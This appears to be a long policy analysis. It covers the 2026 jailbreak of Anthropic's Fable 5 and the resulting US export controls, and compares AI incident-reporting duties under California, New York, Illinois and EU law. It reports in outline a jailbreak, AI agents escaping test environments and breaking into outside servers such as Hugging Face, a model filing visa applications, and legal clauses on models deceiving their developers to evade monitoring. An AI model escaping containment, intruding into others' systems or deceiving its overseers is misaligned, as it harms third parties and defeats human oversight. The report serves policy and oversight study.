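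Amazon's researchers found their own bypass that week. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", but give no time or source. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials during a call about something else, according to two people familiar with Amazon. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. He reportedly added that the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models worried him. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a Politico report, cite a different unnamed person, who said that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. Amazon has not confirmed whether it volunteered the warning or the government asked for it, commenting only that governments often seek its advice on security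 risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Unnamed sources told Axios that at least five other companies also called officials.

Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. But a person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Amodei, its chief executive, around noon. He was on the phone within 75 minutes, the person said, and the company offered other senior leaders in the meantime. An Anthropic source said the company received the 90-minute deadline in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, without details of the threat. Amodei then spoke to about half a dozen senior officials over three calls. Cai and Haslett report that, according to a senior White House official, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the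 model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, abroad or in the United States, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### Why a limit on foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately. Even a passport check would not have been enough, because the rules treat lawful permanent residents like citizens. Checking was harder on the cloud platforms, where the customer is often a company with staff from many countries. Breaking the order carried criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic turned both models off for everyone.

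Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that AWS announced Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost the model overnight.

US officials may have intended the worldwide shutdown. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites a US official who said that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the letter would take the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If this is accurate, officials used a rule about foreigners to withdraw a product from the American market.

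### The case for each side

The officials' case starts with Mythos, the model underlying Fable. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using its hacking skills. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not cross the threshold Mythos had set. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, gave the fullest account on the record. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that officials then imposed the controls "reluctantly".

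Officials may also have had a reason they did not give Anthropic. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. There is little public evidence for this claim, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it in the talks about the jailbreak.

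Anthropic argues that the bypass produced little. It reported on 12 June that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the vulnerabilities found were minor and already known. In Anthropic's later tests, eight other models matched Fable's demonstration attack, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company also argued that withdrawing products over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

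The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what the bypass yielded. Moussouris supports that account, although Anthropic chose to show her the report. Other cybersecurity experts made the same point in an open letter, and the government has published no results of its own. But Anthropic's comparison covers only the outputs in Amazon's report, and officials may reasonably have asked what else the technique could produce with more work. The British team had taken two days to extend a different jailbreak from single answers to multi-step tasks.

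Whether Anthropic "refused" to act depends partly on who is describing it, because asking for more time while leaving the model online looks like a request for evidence to one side and a refusal to the other. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause on Friday would have prevented the whole affair. Anthropic almost certainly couldn't have produced a fix in 90 minutes, since the new classifier took until the end of the month. It could have paused the model temporarily, and offering to do so might have avoided the order, but that would have meant accepting that officials could remove a model without showing their evidence.

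### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The first talks had ended without a deal by Tuesday. According to a US official, Anthropic wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA told it that its changes weren't good enough and asked for more. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown went through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists, one source told Axios.

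On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the controls. His letter, which Axios describes in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. Officials released the version with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if they trusted the approved users more than any filter. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

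He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had added a classifier and made several promises about future cooperation. It restored Fable to its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the company has summarized their view fairly, the original safeguards were already strong, and it is harder to see what justified the shutdown.

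### Whether the directive was lawful

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that BIS has often used such letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Applying one to an AI model, and to every foreigner, was new.

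Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' hacking abilities give a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it sees no precedent for using that regulation to require a licence for people of every nationality.

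The hardest legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A Fable user sends prompts and gets answers but never receives the model's weights or code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

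Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible but separates three things the government might control. The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, but ordinary users have no access to them, so a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Particular answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. A ban on all access is the broadest control, and to justify it the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which is also the factual question in dispute.

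The government's best reply on remote access is that it allows distillation, in which someone puts huge numbers of questions to a model and trains a copy on the answers. If enough access lets a rival reproduce the model's abilities, access starts to resemble a transfer. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay also raises a possible exemption for widely distributed software and a free-speech argument about controls on information.

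On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, testified in July that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not need one. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risks, a kind of assessment he attributed to CAISI.

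No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Developers therefore have to plan for the possibility of another such letter. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's distribution.

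### Whom a cloud provider should tell first

Telling the developer first is usually right for a narrow flaw. The developer can start on a repair at once and quickly check whether other models have the same flaw, and fewer people learn how to exploit it before a fix exists. But a developer with a new product to sell may rate the flaw's severity too low or delay acting on it.

Reporting a flaw to officials first makes sense if the developer doesn't respond or has concealed earlier flaws, or if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and likely targets need a warning. But officials can't repair the model, and they may use whatever legal power is available.

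A host can also tell the developer and the government at the same time and give them the same written evidence. This removes the advantage of speaking first and lets government testers start work while the developer looks for a fix. If every host did this for every jailbreak, officials would get more trivial reports than they could handle. Simultaneous notice therefore suits flaws that look severe, while for other flaws the host can tell the developer a short time before the government. In June, even if Amazon told Anthropic at the first opportunity, Anthropic had at most two days before the subject came up at the White House.

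Unlike outside researchers, a cloud provider waiting for an answer can pause sales of the model on its own platform or block the suspect type of request there. Either step leaves other platforms exposed, but is far less disruptive than a worldwide shutdown and doesn't require government action.

Amazon's roles as host, investor and competitor gave it conflicting interests in June. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire, so it would lose money if Anthropic's value fell. But a rival's shutdown could help Amazon's own models, and Amazon sells cloud services to the government and might want officials to see it as a responsible partner. The investment is weak evidence that Amazon reported in good faith, since deliberately harming Anthropic would have cost Amazon money, but executives could have expected other gains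 to outweigh that loss. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked about the company having "snitched".

The more useful safeguard is a rule that applies whatever the cloud provider's motive. The provider could let its security staff decide when to report, keep its investment and model-building teams out of that decision, and disclose its stake in the report. It should also apply the same threshold to flaws in its own models, because otherwise it could report its rivals' jailbreaks to the US government while handling its own privately.

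### What an agreed escalation path would have to specify

The members of Congress asked when officials first raised their concern, through what channel, whether Anthropic saw the facts and had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide on its return. An agreed path would answer those questions before the next case. It would need at least these terms:

1. The developer names someone who can answer at any hour and has the authority to restrict a model. In June, officials and Anthropic disagreed even about how hard Amodei had been to reach.
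2. The government names one office to receive reports. Bessent heard first in June, although the technical expertise was at CAISI and the NSA.
3. The reporter supplies the prompts, model version and success rate in writing, and the developer and officials get identical copies.
4. The time to respond depends on severity and starts when the developer receives the evidence. A developer that needs longer to build a fix has to offer a temporary restriction in the meantime.
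5. A tester with no stake in the model reproduces the flaw and tries the same technique on competing models, because a jailbreak that works on eight models calls for a different response from one that works on one.
6. Officials start with the narrowest measure that would work, such as a stricter filter or a block on cybersecurity requests, and explain in writing why anything broader is necessary.
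7. The order that restricts a model also lists the tests it must pass to return and names the official who decides.
8. The developer tells every cloud platform that hosts the model, and the platforms tell their customers what has changed and for how long.

The fourth term would be the hardest to negotiate. Developers will want days to train and test a new classifier, but officials will want action within hours in case an attacker finds the same flaw. A temporary restriction makes agreement easier, and the host can enforce it on its own platform if the developer fails to act. The hosting contract would have to allow this, though, and the public can't check whether any current contract does.

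## Legal duties to report and their deadlines

Four laws require developers of frontier models to report some safety incidents to public officials: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act. They cover certain harmful events and, in the American laws, one kind of deception by a model, but not a flaw that someone has merely demonstrated. These laws almost certainly didn't require anyone to report Amazon's finding about Fable 5, however severe it was.

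Two of the four duties are in force. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The EU duty dates from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Most of the Illinois law takes effect on the same day, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

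In the table, "operations" are the calculations a developer uses to train a model, a rough measure of the model's scale.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report | Anyone who trained, or began training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Frontier developers, on much the same definition | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", normally those above 10²⁵ operations |
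| What counts | A "critical safety incident" | Same definition | Essentially the same definition | A "serious incident" |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from deciding that an incident happened, or from learning facts that make this a reasonable belief | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the Code of Practice allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same as California | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
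| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public records requests | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; exempt from public records requests | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; confidentiality rules apply |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

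### Clocks, contents and penalties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts its reporting deadline from when a developer discovers an incident. A company could argue that strange log entries are not yet a discovery and that it has to finish investigating first. That argument is harder to make under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, because the 72-hour deadline also starts when a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A company that waited to report a reportable incident until it had finished its internal investigation, as OpenAI did with Australia, would probably miss New York's deadline.

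A report to either state needs only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act sets no reporting deadline in days, but the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, does. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.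 The Commission reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

California and New York can both pass reports to other parts of government, but they will publish only anonymous totals. California's first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. In the EU, the existence of a report can become public. For example, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed one about a hijacked German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

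Both states apply their penalties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model above the threshold and would have to report its incidents, but neither state could fine it for failing to do so. For large developers, the EU's penalties matter far more. Under the maximum given in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins, and these might uncover incidents that a company should have reported.

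The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is based, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Why the 2026 incidents fell below the state threshold

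California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

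A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. New York copies these definitions almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely tracks both.

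The threshold for reporting is very high. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would have no duty to tell California until somebody was hurt. On the natural reading, the developer also wouldn't have to report an agent that did $900 million of damage to computer systems without injuring anyone, unless the agent had also deceived the developer. A lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk can materialise in part, so that smaller harms count if the same behaviour might have killed 50 people. That reading would make the law much broader, but it isn't the obvious meaning of the words.

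The 24-hour rule has a similar weakness. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Suppose a developer loses control of an agent that has disabled a hospital's systems, but no patient has been harmed yet. Under the clause on loss of control, there is no critical safety incident until someone is injured, so the 24-hour deadline has not started at the point when a warning would be most useful. A sensible company would call the hospital and the police anyway, but the law doesn't clearly require it.

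California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet this threshold, according to a Mission Local report cited by GovAI. The break-in caused no known death or injury and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. An agent that escapes its test environment has got past a control, but it may have exploited a technical weakness without deceiving anyone at the developer. The clause exempts only tests designed to provoke deception, so a test of hacking skill doesn't qualify. Even outside that exemption, the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the statute doesn't explain how to measure that. The officials' reading is probably right, although it doesn't bind a court.

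Other incidents fall outside the reporting duties for the same reasons. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about it. On the published facts, California law set no deadline for Google to report the incident.

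The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader than the final law. It also covered models acting without a user's request, escaped model weights and critical failures of a developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in would have had a much stronger case for qualifying under that wording. The 2026 amendments replaced the wording with California's definition before the original could take effect.

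An event below the reporting threshold can still have legal consequences in California. A break-in by an agent under test should arguably affect the risk summaries that large developers send the state. These developers must also follow their published safety frameworks and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the Attorney General can seek penalties if they break either rule. A company whose framework promised strict isolation for its tests could therefore be liable for an escape it had no duty to report. SB 53 requires a yearly review of who counts as a frontier developer, but not of what counts as an incident, so the threshold won't be reconsidered automatically. Lowering it would take new legislation, as would the reporting duty that Australia is planning.

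### Whether EU law required a report

The AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly than California does, with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The definition covers death or serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta still think the Hugging Face break-in arguably falls outside the definition because it caused none of these.

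The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. That would cover Hugging Face, but the guidelines aren't binding, and a court could decide that they go beyond the Act. The Code of Practice also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, which weakens OpenAI's position because it signed the Code. A company that breaks a commitment in the Code will find it harder to cite the Code as proof that it complies with the Act, though it hasn't automatically breached the Act.

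An agent that read customer records might trigger the clause on fundamental rights even if it damaged nothing, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. But Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported break-ins exposed no personal data.

It is also disputed whether the Act covers incidents that happen during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exempts the incidents, because the agents were being tested. But the people who described the Commission's thinking to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission has a stronger argument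 if the model was already on the market, since the exemption only covers work done before then. Although an unreleased model can do just as much damage to someone else's server, the lawyers' reading fits the text better if the model was unreleased.

The wording of the Act alone probably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in. OpenAI notified EU authorities anyway, which was wise given the Code and the Commission's guidelines. It later notified them of the German wiki incident too, which The Next Web says caused no damage. Companies may file such reports to stay on good terms with the regulator, so a filing doesn't show that they accept a legal duty.

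### The AI Office's first enforcement step

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents after the summer's incidents. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but she didn't name the providers.

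The AI Office's questions are the best public evidence of what the voluntary documents lacked. Stanciuc reports that officials wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Virkkunen described wider requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether developers run models in environments the models can't break out of. These wider requests concern a company's general precautions, so a company can fully report one incident without answering them. OpenAI's disclosure may have been an adequate incident report but given the AI Office too little information to judge the company's safety practices.

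As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to do so, possibly in December, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The matter is still at the first stage of the Act's enforcement process, although headlines have called it an investigation since October.

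At later stages, the AI Office can demand access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The office has said it prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if those dialogues don't resolve its concerns.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, before the Commission could enforce the duty to report, so it could argue that the Commission has no power to fine it for anything it did before 2 August. That argument wouldn't cover the replies it has sent since October. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer can be fined for ignoring a request or for giving incomplete or misleading information in reply. The Commission could therefore find it easier to fine OpenAI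 for a poor reply than for the incident.

### One incident under every law

Suppose that on Wednesday 3 March 2027 an agent in internal testing enters an outside company's server. The developer finds out 40 days later, at 9 a.m. on Monday 12 April, when an engineer reads the logs. The developer is large and has signed the Code of Practice. Its model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and is already on sale in Europe. The agent didn't deceive its developer or take any personal data.

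In a second version, the server handles ambulance dispatch. The agent's activity slows it down, an ambulance arrives late, and a patient suffers a serious injury as a result. The developer learns this the same morning.

| Law | Server entry only | Server entry and a serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| California | No duty | 27 April |
| New York | No duty | 9 a.m. on 15 April |
| Illinois | No duty | 9 a.m. on 15 April, if its clock starts like New York's |
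| EU AI Act, by its own text | Probably no duty, though the Commission's guidelines point the other way | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice | 17 April, if the breach is "serious" | 17 April if the breach is "serious", otherwise 27 April |

Small changes to the facts would change these dates. If the dispatch system is still failing on 12 April and other patients are in danger, the American laws require the developer to alert a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on 13 April. If the patient dies, the Code's deadline for reporting the death is 22 April. If the ambulance service is seriously and irreversibly disrupted, that deadline moves up to 14 April. A sprained wrist would probably count as bodily injury under the American laws but not as serious harm to health in the EU.

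If the agent deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, the three American laws apply even without an injury. The deadlines are then those in the right-hand column. Establishing that such deception occurred may take longer than the deadline allows. An engineer can see from the logs that an agent reached a server, but to show that it misled its monitors, the engineer must reconstruct what it did and what the monitors recorded.

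The developer may also learn of the injury after it learns of the break-in. If it learns of the injury at 9 a.m. on 20 April, California's 15-day deadline would presumably fall on 5 May and New York's 72-hour deadline at 9 a.m. on 23 April, because a break-in without an injury is not a reportable incident. A developer that never asks the server's owner what happened might therefore never face either deadline.

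None of these laws sets a time limit for finding an incident, so the 40 days before anyone read the logs don't count toward the developer's reporting deadline. A rival that checked its logs every night would have to report the same incident more than a month earlier. New York's rule on reasonable belief prevents a company from delaying its conclusion that an incident occurred, but doesn't require the company to look for incidents.

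A similar case could arise as the new laws take effect. If the agent entered the server on 3 December 2026, a developer that took 40 days to notice would find out on 12 January 2027. New York's deadline depends on what the developer knows, so the state could argue that the report is due even though the incident happened before the law took effect. American courts generally presume that new statutes don't apply to past events, so the developer would have a reasonable defence, but filing the report would cost much less than testing that defence in court.

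### Data protection and cybersecurity duties

General laws on data breaches and cybersecurity can apply to the same event, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act both state that their duties add to those in other laws. The duties under the general laws fall mainly on the organisation whose systems or data the agent reached. In the example, that is the outside company, which may not know about the break-in until the developer tells it.

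If the company's server held personal data covered by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the company normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The developer may have its own duties if the agent copied personal data into the developer's logs, because it then holds records about people with whom it has no relationship. The developer's lawyers would need to check the logs for personal data before deciding that only the other company has to report.

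The EU's NIS2 rules cover medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, as well as some smaller ones. An ambulance dispatcher, for example, could well be covered. After a significant incident, these organisations must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A break-in that doesn't disrupt a service or cause considerable loss might not be significant enough to require a report.

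In the United States, every state has a law on breaches of personal information. Since January 2026, California has required businesses to tell affected residents within 30 days, with some exceptions. Companies listed on a US stock exchange must also disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. All these laws depend on personal data, disruption or financial importance, regardless of whether an AI agent was responsible. An agent that only reads a server's technical files may therefore not trigger a reporting duty for either company.

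### What cloud providers have to report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act put the duty to report on whoever trained the model, or began to, so a cloud provider that only sells the model, as Amazon does with Claude, has no duty under them to report an incident involving it. The AI Act likewise places its duties on the model's provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The companies behind the main cloud platforms also build models, and for those that pass the thresholds, they have the same duties as any other developer.

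New York penalises "any person" who deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The provision is probably aimed at large developers, since only they have to file these statements, but its wording gives cloud providers a good reason to check that each developer whose model they host has filed. It doesn't require cloud providers to report incidents.

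Cloud providers have duties under the general laws. NIS2 covers cloud computing services, so a provider must report an incident that seriously disrupts its own platform, whatever the cause. If an AI agent reaches personal data that the provider stores for a customer, EU law requires the provider to tell that customer without undue delay. The customer then decides whether to notify the authorities.

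A cloud provider can also report voluntarily, because New York and California both accept reports from members of the public. Officials in both states are required to review reports from developers, but not those from anyone else. Voluntary reporting could be useful if a cloud provider believed that a developer was hiding an incident, but there is no deadline and no penalty for not reporting.

A cloud host can also delay the developer's own report by not promptly sharing what it finds. The AWS staff who review flagged Fable 5 traffic could find evidence of a reportable incident before Anthropic does. California gives the developer 15 days to report after it discovers the incident, and a court might not treat a host's knowledge as the developer's. If AWS found the evidence on 12 April and told Anthropic a week later, Anthropic could argue that its deadline was 4 May instead of 27 April. A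 clause in the hosting contract requiring the host to notify the developer within 24 hours would remove most of that delay.

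## Reporting to the US federal government without a statute

No federal law clearly requires AI developers to report a model's misbehavior to the federal government. Officials have still asked developers for information in six ways since 2024: testing agreements, an executive order, a signed accord, a public demand, a set of recommended practices and, in December 2026, a list of deadlines. An executive order directs federal agencies and can't impose a new duty on private companies unless a statute already gives the president that power. The accord, the demand and the practices have even less legal force.

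| Instrument | What the government asks for | Who receives or oversees it | How fast | If a company doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements, since August 2024 | Access to new models for testing | CAISI | Before and after release | CAISI can't test the model |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Access to the most capable models | Federal government | Up to 30 days before release | No penalty, because access is voluntary |
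| White House Accord, 29 September | Four layers of controls and audits | A White House working group | Dates added in December | No legal penalty |
| Super Intelligence Force's demand, 9 October | Disclosure and repair of incidents | The Force, affected organisations and the public | "Immediately" | No penalty specified |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, 16 October | Reports of agents breaking their operators' limits, and of near misses | NIST, the NSA and CISA | No binding deadline | No penalty |
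| Deadlines under the accord, 3 December | Internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards | Super Intelligence Force | 31 December for teams and auditors, 31 January for standards | No legal penalty |

### Testing agreements and the June order

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST announced that the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. Under these agreements, the government often tells the developer about a flaw. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But testing before release won't reveal incidents that happen afterward, such as an agent breaking into someone's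 server two months later.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the "tiny" centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If CAISI published its assessments, outsiders could check who was right in cases like Fable 5, where officials and Anthropic both cited its work to support their positions.

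The executive order of 2 June 2026 calls for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. It disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order also provides for a vulnerability clearinghouse. A clearinghouse collects reports from many finders and passes each to whoever can fix the problem, so it is probably more useful for bugs that models discover in other companies' software than for a model's own misbehaviour.

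Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. Lawfare notes that OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI could legally have declined, but it had just seen the government act against Anthropic, which had asked for more time.

### The accord and the October demand

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft were not among the signatories. Fischer and Presta write that the accord commits the six companies to four layers of controls and audits. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which means that it is not legally binding.

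On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to put the accord into practice (Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*). It is under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson. Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

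The Force got its first case within a week. Anthropic, which had discovered the incidents in late September, told the State Department on 8 October about the visa applications its model had submitted, and told the Force the next day. The Force responded with a public statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces in full. It told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to provide "remediation services" to them and to any Americans it had harmed. The Force also said that all AI companies, including those that had not signed the accord, must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", cooperate with law enforcement, repair the damage and add safeguards against a repeat.

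The Force called this process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation", but the statement cites no statute. It refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, presumably the accord, and to the government's general responsibility to protect its systems and citizens. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement leaves enforcement and penalties unclear. It also doesn't define an incident, so a developer can't tell whether the demand covers an agent that tried to escape a test and failed. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

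Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is responsible for turning the demand into a process. Stan writes that Michael's system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. The White House's account of the meeting mentions no discussion of new laws or rules.

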